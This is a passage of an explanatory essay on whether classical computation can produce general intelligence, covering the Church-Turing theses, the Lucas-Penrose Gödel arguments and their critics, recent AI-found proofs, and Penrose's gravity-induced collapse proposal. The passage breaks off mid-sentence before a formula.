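# Arguments that classical computation cannot produce general intelligence, and what other physical substrates would need

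## What it would mean for classical computation to fall short

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Almost everyone trying to build one uses digital computers, and most of them assume that the digital computer is the right kind of machine, even if other things are still missing. A scattered group of mathematicians, physicists, philosophers and engineers disagree. Some hold that no digital computer can have general intelligence. Others accept that one could, but only with more time, energy or money than anyone could supply. Several propose a different substrate (the physical material and process that carries out a computation), such as light, trapped atoms or living neurons.

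These arguments concern the limits of classical computation, which applies step-by-step rules to definite symbols without using quantum superposition (a quantum state that combines several alternatives). Laptops and data centres full of AI chips work this way. Analog and quantum computers are not classical in this sense, because analog computers operate on continuously varying quantities and the basic units of quantum computers can be in superpositions.

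The standard mathematical model of classical computation is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions. The tape is unlimited, unlike the memory of any real computer. Turing also showed that a single universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape holds a description of that machine, which is why one laptop can run any program that fits in its memory.

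### The halting problem

A function is uncomputable if no Turing machine can calculate it for every input, however much time it has. Most functions on whole numbers are uncomputable, because programs are finite texts that can all be put in a numbered list, while Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets implies that no such list can contain all of these functions. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program does not always settle this, since a program that is still going after a year may stop the next day.

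In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2022) sets out the proof at length. In short, suppose someone has written a program H that, for any program and any input, correctly prints "halts" or "loops" and then stops. A second program, D, takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text as input. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "loops", D stops. Now suppose D is run on its own text. If D stops, H must have printed "loops", and if D runs forever, H must have printed "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

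The halting problem result rules out a single checker that works for every program, but someone may still write one that works for a particular program. It applies only to Turing machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) points out that Turing did not prove limits on every possible kind of machine. The proof also doesn't show that people can do better than Turing machines. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose try to show that from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a related result.

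### Three theses that share a name

The original Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing put forward independently, holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper could follow to an answer in a finite number of steps, without insight or ingenuity. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did this for a living. The evidence for the thesis is good. Several logicians defined what such a worker could calculate in very different ways, but their definitions all cover the same functions, and nobody has found a counterexample. The thesis doesn't settle what a brain can do, unless brains work by rote, or what a machine made of some exotic material can do.

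The physical Church-Turing thesis is the conjecture that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Whether it is true depends on what counts as computing. If space is continuous, a falling rock passes through positions whose coordinates are uncomputable numbers, but nobody can use this to solve a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* therefore requires a process that people can use. They must be able to build the device, keep it working, specify beforehand which function it is meant to calculate, set the input, read the output, and repeat the run. A machine that met these conditions for an uncomputable function would be a hypercomputer, and so far hypercomputers exist only as designs.

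In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch extended the conjecture from computing to simulation. He proposed that a universal computing machine that works "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that could be realized with finite resources. A simulation is perfect in his sense if no experiment on its inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original system. Deutsch recognized that Turing's machine fails this standard if classical physics is true, because a classical system has a continuum of possible states and a Turing machine has only countably many possible inputs. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir later replaced perfect simulation with approximation. In their version, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.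 Arguments about brains need this version, which is a stronger claim than the conjecture about computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its truth as an open question. Deutsch saw nothing paradoxical in a physical theory that allowed some device to solve the halting problem, and his principle would be false if such a theory survived its tests.

The extended Church-Turing thesis adds efficiency. In one common form, if any device computes a function in time *T*(*n*) for inputs of size *n*, then a Turing machine computes it in time *T*(*n*)<sup>*k*</sup> for some fixed *k*. Exotic hardware could then save a great deal of time, but it could never turn an intractable problem into an easy one. (A problem is intractable if it is computable in principle but needs time or memory that grows too fast with its size to be practical.)

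Quantum computers could refute only the extended thesis, because for some problems they have much faster methods than any known classical one. Deutsch found that his universal quantum computer computes exactly the same functions on whole numbers as Turing's machine. A person with enough time and paper could track its state by multiplying matrices. So if intelligence depends on an uncomputable function, an ordinary quantum computer could not produce it either.

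### The default argument for digital AGI

The usual case for AGI on digital machines starts from the one example of general intelligence that everybody accepts.

1. A brain is a finite physical system, and its activity produces a person's intelligent behaviour.
2. A computer can simulate the known physical laws that govern this activity to any required accuracy.
3. So a computer with the right program, the right starting data, and enough memory and time could reproduce the brain's behaviour.

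This argument is an existence proof, and nobody has to build AGI that way. Even if the argument fails, a digital machine that works quite unlike a brain might still do everything people do.

The 1936 thesis of Church and Turing does not imply that a digital computer can simulate the brain, though people sometimes say it does. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1992 that the possibility of such a simulation follows trivially from Church's thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Church and Turing argued about clerks working with pencils, and that whether a computer can simulate a brain depends on the laws of physics.

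Physics gives some support to the claim that a brain is finite. Deutsch cites a bound from black hole theory that a system inside a surface of area *A* has at most exp(*Ac*³/4*ħG*) distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, *ħ* the reduced Planck constant and *G* the gravitational constant. For a surface the size of a human head, the exponent is roughly 10<sup>68</sup>, so the number of states is finite, though far too large for any engineer to work with. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann in effect denies finiteness when she describes neural networks whose connection strengths have infinitely many exact digits.

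The claim about physical laws attracts the most criticism. Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but thinks that known physics is incomplete, and that the missing part, which concerns gravity and quantum states, is uncomputable. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff place the relevant process in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. Other critics accept the known laws but dispute the accuracy of a simulation, arguing that chaotic brain activity magnifies every rounding error.

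Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a system obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way no Turing machine can simulate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature, and nothing suggests that they occur in brains. Still, the theorem means that the claim that a computer can accurately simulate a particular system requires evidence about that system, not just a general appeal to "the laws of physics".

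The argument still holds if some questions about a system are uncomputable, because a computer may still be able to simulate the system. A computer can simulate any Turing machine step by step, although no program can tell in every case whether the machine will stop. A brain could likewise be easy to simulate from moment to moment, even if no general method can answer some questions about its unlimited future.

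The conclusion rests on two more assumptions. The first, in the phrase "the right program", is that somebody can write the model down. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, where artificial intelligence got its name, stated this as a conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, deny this. The second assumption, in the phrase "enough memory and time", is that the required memory and time will be available. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues that the computing time needed to construct a human-like mind grows beyond what is feasible, and the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues that digital chips are running out of affordable improvements.

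### Why randomness does not help

Adding a source of random numbers to a Turing machine does not get it past the limit, and there is a short proof of this. The question arises because a Turing machine has no randomness, while brains are noisy and, on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, some events in nature are truly random.

Suppose a machine that flips coins gives the right value of some function, for every input, with probability above one half. Then the function is computable, because an ordinary computer can find the same value without flipping coins. It works through the possible sequences of flips, short ones first, and for each answer adds up the probability of the sequences that lead to it. Once the total for an answer passes one half, the computer prints that answer, which must be the right one.

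The function is still computable if the coin-flipping machine has a lower chance of getting all of it right, as long as that chance is above zero. Some finite opening run of flips raises the chance to, say, 99 percent, and a program with that run written into it can take the majority vote as before. We may not know which run this is, but computability requires only that such a program exist. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved the general result that if a probabilistic Turing machine has a positive probability of producing a particular infinite sequence, that sequence is computable. *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (2013) restates this result.

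A machine that prints its coin flips forever will, with probability one, print an uncomputable sequence, because there are only countably many computable ones and each has probability zero. But nobody can make it print a particular uncomputable sequence, or run it again to check the one it printed. Randomness helps when any member of a large class will do. For example, *Degrees of Randomized Computability* (2019) states that a probabilistic algorithm can, with probability as close to one as desired, compute a function that no computable function dominates.

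Intelligence may be like this, since a question can have many intelligent answers and any of them would do. Even so, noise in the brain gives no reason to prefer neurons, because a digital computer with a chip that samples physical noise would have the same advantage, and such chips are ordinary hardware.

### Simulated storms

Searle accepted that a computer could reproduce everything a person says and does, as the default argument concludes, but he denied that this would give it a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he compared it to a simulation of a storm, which represents rain but gets nobody wet because it produces no water.

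The comparison works for wetness, which depends on the material, but fails for properties that lie in the pattern of activity and its results. A simulated calculator really adds, and Rapaport observes that a computer programmed to compose in the style of Bach really does write music, good or bad. AGI is defined by the tasks it can do, so it is like addition in this respect. A valid proof is still valid if a simulated mathematician produced it. Consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the system, could be either kind of property. David Pearce, a philosopher whose case rests on the unity of conscious experience, thinks it depends on the material, as wetness does.

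### Five meanings of "insufficient"

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sorted fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines and found that one label often covers several claims. Enactivism, roughly the view that a mind depends on a living body's interactions with its surroundings, can mean that those interactions are uncomputable, that they need analog processing, or that they need a living system. The claim that classical computation is insufficient for general intelligence can likewise mean any of five things, and each would require something different of an alternative substrate.

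- Uncomputable: no Turing machine can do what is required, given any amount of time. The halting problem is an example. Only a working hypercomputer would be an improvement, and the physical Church-Turing thesis would have to be false.
- Intractable: a program exists but takes far too long. To test a logical formula with 300 variables by writing out its truth table takes 2<sup>300</sup> rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A rival machine would need a method whose running time grows much more slowly, and a machine that is merely a thousand times faster would hardly change the picture.
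- Impossible to model: nobody can write the program in the first place, as when no set of equations will predict how two people's conversation unfolds. Faster or stranger hardware does not solve this by itself, because it too would need a design, unless people could grow or train it without a model of the result.
- Not conscious: the machine does the tasks and has no experience. It might describe the pain of a scraped knee perfectly and feel nothing. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat consciousness and intelligence as separate in principle, though they find that the features associated with each overlap a good deal. An objection of this kind can be correct and leave AGI, as defined here, untouched.
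- Too costly: the machine would work, but nobody could afford to build or run it. A digital copy of a brain that used the output of a power station would be a poor substitute for an organ that runs on about 20 watts. Here a rival substrate has to win on price and energy for the same work, with the cost of manufacture and of moving data included.

Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such proof has won general acceptance. This is a fair test for objections that claim cognition is uncomputable. But he sets physical limits aside, so an engineer could accept his whole argument and still think digital AGI would require too many resources.

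## Lucas and Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 John Lucas offered a proof of the kind Rapaport asks for, and Roger Penrose published two more, in 1989 and 1994. All three start from the incompleteness theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorems are about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and mechanical rules of proof whose theorems a computer could list. Roughly, they show that for every consistent formal system there is a true sentence the system cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose hold that people can see that this sentence is true. If they are right, mathematicians do something that no digital computer could do, however long it ran.

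### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The usual example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Gödel's first theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser later gave it, is that if a formal system F is consistent and includes a modest amount of arithmetic, there is an arithmetical sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove. The second theorem is that such an F cannot prove Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency.

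Gödel's proof uses a sentence G(F) that amounts to "this is not provable in F". Arithmetic has no word for "this", so he had to get the same effect with numbers:

1. Give every formula and every proof in F a code number, much as a computer stores text.
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is an arithmetical formula for "*y* is the code of a proof in F of the formula with code *x*".
3. Take a formula with one blank and code *x*. Fill the blank with the number *x* itself, and call the code of the resulting sentence diag(*x*). This operation is mechanical too, so arithmetic can express it.
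4. Let D be the formula "no number is the code of a proof in F of the sentence with code diag( )", and let *d* be its code. Fill D's blank with *d*. The result is G(F).

The sentence with code diag(*d*) is G(F) itself, so G(F) is true exactly if F does not prove it. If F did prove it, some number would code that proof. F can prove this by calculation, so it would also prove the negation of G(F) and be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F), and G(F) is true. This reasoning can be carried out inside F, so F proves "if Con(F), then G(F)". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G(F), so a consistent F cannot prove Con(F), which is the second theorem.

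G(F) and Con(F) are both Π₁ sentences. A Π₁ sentence is a statement that every whole number passes some mechanical test or, equivalently, that a certain program never halts. Most of the later dispute is about Π₁ sentences.

A stronger system can often prove statements that a weaker one cannot. The philosopher Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of second-order arithmetic, which deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers. It proves Con(PA) but not its own consistency. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic but not its own, and the pattern continues without end.

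### The arguments of 1961 and 1989

Lucas's argument, from his article *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine can prove every arithmetical truth that a certain person can prove. Its outputs are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove G(F).
3. The person can see that G(F) is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
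5. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer could add G(F) to the machine as a new axiom. But that makes it a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, and Lucas would repeat his argument using that sentence.

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued about the standards that mathematicians share, and no longer about one person:

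1. Suppose that mathematicians decide what is true by following an algorithm, which is equivalent to a formal system F.
2. Mathematicians do not bow to obscure rules. They must be able to reduce each step of a proof to something simple and obvious, so they can come to see that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.
3. Anyone who sees that F is sound also sees that F is consistent and that G(F) is true.
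4. F cannot prove G(F).
5. So mathematicians can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

### Knowing that F is consistent

Most critics attack Lucas's third premise. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F proves that conditional as well. To conclude that G(F) is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. People may well know that PA is consistent, but the F in Lucas's argument has to match everything a person can do in arithmetic, and it could be as complicated as a brain.

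Careful people can also be wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege believed in his system for the foundations of arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Someone who applied Lucas's argument to Frege's system in 1901 would have wrongly concluded that its Gödel sentence was true.

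Koellner illustrates the problem with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to a Π₁ sentence, so adding it to PA gives a consistent system if and only if the hypothesis is true. In 2018 nobody knew whether it was true, so nobody could tell whether that system was consistent. Lucas and Penrose might answer that they mean an idealized mathematician, who could find out in principle. But a mathematician who could determine the consistency of every formal system could also determine the truth of every Π₁ sentence, and so could solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. Assuming that such a mathematician exists therefore assumes the argument's conclusion.

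Penrose's second premise is meant to avoid this assumption. The philosopher Chalmers (1995) objects in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually prints "yes" or "no". A result of the logician William Craig implies that some set of axioms and rules has the same output, but the rules may be about as complex as the brain. Every line of a written proof can be obvious even if the process that found the lines is not. For example, engineers today can inspect every number in a trained neural network and still can't tell from those numbers whether everything it will assert about arithmetic is consistent.

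Penrose (1996) replied to Chalmers and eight other critics. He accepted that it was logically possible for people to follow an unknowable algorithm, but he found it far-fetched. Such an algorithm would have to settle Π₁ sentences that lie beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and he argued that this ability did not help our ancestors survive. He thought it more likely that natural selection had favoured a general capacity for understanding, which was not computational. He added that engineers who built a robot mathematician would know the procedures that had produced it, even if the finished robot was too complicated to follow, and could construct the matching formal system from those procedures.

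Neither reply solves the problem. A general learning algorithm would have helped our ancestors as much as a non-computational understanding would, so the appeal to natural selection doesn't favour one over the other. Someone who can write down a robot's formal system still doesn't know that the system is sound.

Engineers could also build a machine that keeps adding consistency statements to its own axioms. Logicians have studied how to continue this process past every finite stage. After infinitely many additions, one adds the statement that the combined system is consistent, and continues. Turing showed in 1939 that such sequences together prove every true Π₁ sentence. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Feferman agrees with Penrose that no algorithm fixed in advance can organize all the stages. But nobody has shown that people can organize them all either, and Chalmers suspects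 that people also reach a step too complex for them.

Like Penrose, Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he writes that the Gödel argument does nothing to strengthen this opinion. Penrose held that people recognize the truth of G(F) by understanding what F is about. Feferman answers that they can also use proof theory, which reduces the consistency of one system to that of another that they have better reasons to trust. He adds that all the mathematics used in science appears to fit into a system that logicians can reduce to PA in this way, so trusting it requires no special grasp of infinite sets. Penrose replied that he needs only Π₁ sentences, which have a definite truth value even for people with doubts about large infinite sets. This is fair, but it does not explain how people come to know that a complicated F is consistent.

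### Mathematicians who make mistakes

Gödel's theorem puts no limit on what an inconsistent system can prove, so a machine that is sometimes wrong escapes the argument. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection to Penrose. Penrose replied that individual errors do not matter because mathematicians can correct them, and that if human reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse along with mathematics. Chalmers doesn't want to rest his case on errors, since he thinks it would be odd if people could see the truth of Gödel sentences only because their reasoning was unsound.

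Still, AGI has to match people, and people fall short of the ideal. Penrose allowed that it may seem reasonable to think of actual mathematicians as computational even if the ideal they strive for is not, but he asked how computational beings could strive for such an ideal at all. Computability theory has an elementary answer. To determine whether another program ever halts, a program can first output "no", then run the other program and change its output to "yes" if that program stops. Its output is eventually right and stays right in every case, although it never confirms that a "no" is final. So a computer can approach an uncomputable standard by correcting its mistakes.

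The word "see" has a related ambiguity. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* distinguishes a formal proof of the Gödel sentence within the system, which people can't produce either, from a conviction reached by informal pattern-matching. If a well-founded conviction counts as seeing for people, it should count for machines too, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a computer from printing well-founded guesses alongside its proofs.

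### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof can settle, or both. His examples were Diophantine problems, which concern whole-number solutions of polynomial equations.

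Suppose that the sentences people could ever prove, with unlimited time and paper, are exactly the theorems of some formal system F. Suppose also that people prove only truths, so F is consistent. Then G(F) is true and F cannot prove it, so people cannot prove it. They cannot disprove it either, because it is true. So if the mind is a machine, there is a true sentence that it can never prove or disprove.

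Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that no problem is beyond human reason, but he did not claim to have proved either. He saw that a machine might match human mathematical intuition exactly, as long as people could not both identify the machine and know that it worked correctly.

Koellner shows that this caution was justified. He uses a formal system called EAT, which adds two notions to arithmetic. One is truth, and the other is "absolute provability", which stands for what an idealized human mind could prove. He makes the idealized mind very powerful so as to give Lucas and Penrose every advantage. It knows all the truths of elementary logic, for example, most of which have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. William Reinhardt proved Gödel's either-or statement in EAT. He and Timothy Carlson also settled how three versions of the claim that the mind is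 a machine fare there:

- Some machine has exactly the same mathematical output as the idealized mind. This is consistent with EAT.
- The idealized mind knows that some machine matches it. This is consistent with EAT too.
- The idealized mind knows of one particular machine that it matches it. EAT refutes this.

So these principles allow you to know that you are a Turing machine, but not which one. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose mistakenly inferred the first claim from the third. EAT contains every assumption they state, so their early arguments cannot succeed without further assumptions.

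Some philosophers doubt the idealization itself. According to Raatikainen's review of a 2016 collection on Gödel's disjunction, Stewart Shapiro doubts that any notion of ideal human knowability is sharp enough to support the argument. The review also reports that Timothy Williamson thinks there is no principled place to stop idealizing, in which case every mathematical truth is provable in principle.

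### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose added new assumptions and gave an argument that does not require anyone to find the formal system F consistent by examining it. Most reviewers overlooked this argument, partly because its clearest statement is in an imaginary conversation with a robot. In this argument, "I am F" is short for "F contains all the methods of mathematical proof open to people".

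1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the supposition, this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. I have reached this by reasoning alone, so I can prove "if I am F, then G(F′)".
6. On the supposition, F proves whatever I can prove, so F proves this conditional. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′).
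7. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F. Since F could be any formal system, I am not any formal system.

Chalmers found none of the earlier arguments' obvious flaws in this one. He took its conclusion to be "I cannot *know* that I am F". Even that would rule out discovering one's own program through brain research. Penrose insisted on the stronger conclusion, "I am not F", because the first step supposes only that I am F, not that I know it.

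The problem is the second step, which assumes confidence that one's own reasoning is sound. Chalmers, building on discussions with Daryl McCullough, showed that this confidence leads to a contradiction by itself. His argument applies to any thinker that can do basic arithmetic, can tell what it believes and draw consequences from its beliefs, and is certain that its beliefs are consistent. Gödel's method gives a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". If the thinker believed S, it would believe both that it believes S and that it does not, so its beliefs would be inconsistent. The thinker can follow this reasoning and is certain of its own consistency, so it concludes that it does not believe S. But that conclusion is equivalent to S, so the thinker now believes S, and its beliefs are inconsistent.

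This proof does not depend on the thinker being a computer. A mind with uncomputable powers would run into the same contradiction, so the contradiction in step 7 is not evidence that people are not machines. Stern reached the same conclusion in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* by writing the argument in logical notation. The argument needs the principle that whatever people can prove is true, and the rule that once something has a proof, people can also prove that it is provable. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that these two are jointly inconsistent if they apply to all sentences, including sentences about provability.

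Penrose's answer was to restrict the thinker to Π₁ sentences. He imagined an oracle that asserts a Π₁ sentence exactly when it is true. The oracle can privately trust itself without contradiction, because the troublesome sentence S is not a Π₁ sentence, so the oracle can't assert it. Penrose is right about the oracle, but his own argument needs more than Π₁ sentences, because "I am F" is a claim about everything people can prove, and he has to add it to F and reason from it. Stern notes that restricting the principles to arithmetic undermines both the claim that F′ is sound and the claim that I can prove "if I am F, then G(F′)".

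### Koellner's system DTK

Gödel expected that a good solution to paradoxes of this kind would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018) tested this expectation in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*. EAT was too weak for this because its notion of truth does not apply to sentences that mention truth, so he used a richer system called DTK, which extends a theory of truth by Feferman.

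DTK is named after its three special predicates, for being determinate, true and knowable. The determinacy predicate prevents paradox. A sentence such as "this sentence is not true" is indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false, while every sentence of ordinary arithmetic is determinate. Corradini and Galvan (2024) set out the main rules in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*. One may always infer a sentence from the claim that it is true or knowable. But someone who has proved a sentence may call it true or knowable only after also proving that it is determinate.

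Penrose's argument breaks this condition twice. In DTK, "I am F" means that F proves exactly the knowable sentences, including those about truth and knowledge, and this claim is indeterminate. DTK therefore does not allow step 3 to treat "I am F" as a true axiom. Nor does it allow step 5 to treat the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)" as something people can know, because the conditional contains the same indeterminate claim.

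Besides finding the mistake, Koellner showed that DTK proves Gödel's either-or statement but can neither prove nor refute either of its two claims, that the mind surpasses every machine in arithmetic or that some arithmetical truths are beyond human proof. These results hold even with stronger principles about knowability, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help settle either claim. Stern constructed a theory in which Penrose's strategy works, but only by relying on a feature he regards as pathological.

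Corradini and Galvan (2022) defend a weaker version of Penrose's argument in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*. They read "I am F" as a claim about arithmetical sentences only, which makes it determinate and makes both of the disputed steps legitimate. The argument then shows only that if a formal system matches people on all of arithmetic, there is at least one truth outside pure arithmetic that people can know and the system cannot prove.

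Their later paper also allows for a machine that is better than people at arithmetic, but people could never know that such a machine was consistent. They take this to show that mind and machine differ in kind. This matters less for AGI, because their theorem is compatible with a computer that proves every arithmetical truth people can prove. DTK is also a formal system, so a computer could derive the theorem about the difference between minds and machines.

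### What AI's proofs change

Computers have recently done well at the kind of mathematical work Lucas and Penrose had in mind. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to hard optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

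On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) describes outside computer checks that confirmed it.

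These proofs do not refute the Gödel argument. Lean accepts a proof only if it follows from accepted axioms by fixed rules, so its conclusion is a theorem of a known formal system. A Turing machine listing all the theorems of that system would eventually list this one. Lucas and Penrose claim that people can recognize truths outside any such list, and a proof of a theorem on the list does not bear on that claim. Mathematicians now know that the system in Koellner's example, PA with the Riemann hypothesis added, is consistent, but they learned this from a proof, not by inspecting the system.

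The proofs do undercut a looser claim that often accompanies the Gödel argument, that finding deep proofs takes an insight no computer can have. Feferman wrote in 1995 that mathematicians arrive at proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, for which there are no general rules, and that machines cannot share this understanding. He was right that nobody finds deep theorems by listing every possible proof, which would take far too long. Claude, running on ordinary digital chips, did not do that either, but picked out promising ideas from an enormous number of useless ones.

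Penrose made a similar prediction about conversation in 1996. He did not believe that a computer could keep up the easy, intelligent-sounding talk of the robot in his book, and he expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a machine without understanding. Chatbots now talk this way every day. Similar predictions have continued, and in *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, Smith, Smith and Stocks argue that language models produce only an "illusion of thinking". Part of their evidence is a model that made 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but went wrong after four or five in a river-crossing puzzle. This shows that the model's abilities were uneven, but it is weak evidence about what digital computers can ever do, and the 2026 proofs count against the broader conclusion.

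A defender of Penrose could reply that Claude borrowed the insight from people, since it learned from mathematics they had written and Alpöge guided its approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). This is a reasonable point about how much credit Claude deserves, but it is less convincing as an argument about computability, because human mathematicians also learn from their predecessors, and Claude could not have copied a construction that was new to the experts.

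The proofs also weaken Penrose's doubt that natural selection or deliberate engineering could produce an algorithm for advanced mathematics. Engineers trained Claude with procedures that run on a computer, and it became good at mathematics they could not do themselves. Claude is still not the algorithm Penrose described, which would be sound and would prove every Π₁ sentence that people can prove.

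Penrose still held his view long after *Shadows of the Mind*. He explains why he believes that consciousness goes beyond computable physics in a conversation recorded in 2024 and released in November 2026 in FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*. The conversation predates both proofs, so he is not responding to them.

### What physics would have to supply

If the Gödel argument worked, the brain would need a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate, and an artificial mind would need the same process or another like it. A different kind of chip or an ordinary quantum computer would not be enough. Penrose suggests that the process may be a proposed collapse of quantum states caused by gravity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that some critics question whether his claims about physics would follow even if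 the argument about minds were correct.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that no behaviour could reveal such a process. A person says and writes only a finite amount in a lifetime, and for any finite record there is a program that prints it. Penrose answered that the same is true of the recorded positions of the planets, yet astronomers learn physical laws from them. He also pointed out that a program with a stored answer for every possible conversation would need exponentially more memory than the person it imitates.

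Penrose compared the question with determinism. No experiment shows directly that the planets move deterministically. Physicists test Newton's theory by its predictions, and they can show from its mathematics that the theory is deterministic. A non-computable theory would have to win acceptance in the same way, by making predictions that experiments confirm. Penrose acknowledged in 1996 that nobody had yet found such a theory.

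## Penrose's proposal that gravity collapses quantum states

Penrose's candidate for the missing theory is a law under which gravity causes a superposition of two states to collapse into one of them, without an observer or measurement. He calls this process objective reduction. He and Hameroff think that brains use it in microtubules, but the proposal about gravity could be true even if brains don't use it. Physicists have tested part of the gravity proposal.

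### Why Penrose looks to collapse

In *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, Penrose (2012) explains how he gets from Gödel's theorem to gravity. He accepts that the equations of known physics seem essentially computable, though he has some reservations about chaos and continuous quantities. He therefore argues that if human understanding is not computable, it must depend on undiscovered laws. He sees only one large gap in known physics that could matter for the brain.

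Quantum mechanics has two rules for how a state changes. Left alone, a state follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic and preserves superpositions. When someone measures the system, the state jumps to one of the alternatives in the superposition, and the theory gives only the probability of each. The two rules conflict because a measuring device consists of atoms that should also follow the Schrödinger equation.

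Many physicists deny that quantum states collapse. They point to decoherence, the loss of observable quantum interference when a system becomes entangled with its surroundings. In the many-worlds interpretation, all the alternatives continue to exist, and decoherence explains why the people in each one see a single outcome. Penrose thinks the Schrödinger equation implies this if it has no exceptions, and he takes that as a sign that the equation needs changing. If many-worlds is right, his proposal fails because there is no collapse for a non-computable law to govern.

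Penrose holds that collapse is a real event and that its outcome is not always random. He suggests that in a suitably organized brain, "some subtle non-computational decision" determines which alternative survives.

### The lifetime of a superposition

Penrose published his main argument for gravity's role in *On Gravity's role in Quantum State Reduction* (1996), and Itzhaki (2026), in *Wavefunction Collapse in String Theory*, summarizes it. In general relativity, a mass curves the space and time around it. A small lump of matter in a superposition of two positions should therefore produce a superposition of two slightly different spacetimes. To describe how a state changes, physicists need a definite way to carry it forward in time, but each spacetime has its own, and nothing picks out one that works for both. Penrose treats this ambiguity as an uncertainty in the superposition's energy.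 An unstable atomic nucleus also has an uncertain energy, and the larger the uncertainty, the sooner it tends to decay. By analogy, the superposition should last for an average time of

*τ* = *ħ*/*E*

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. To define *E*, let δ*ρ* be the difference between the density of matter in one alternative and in the other, at each point in space. In the form used by Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*,

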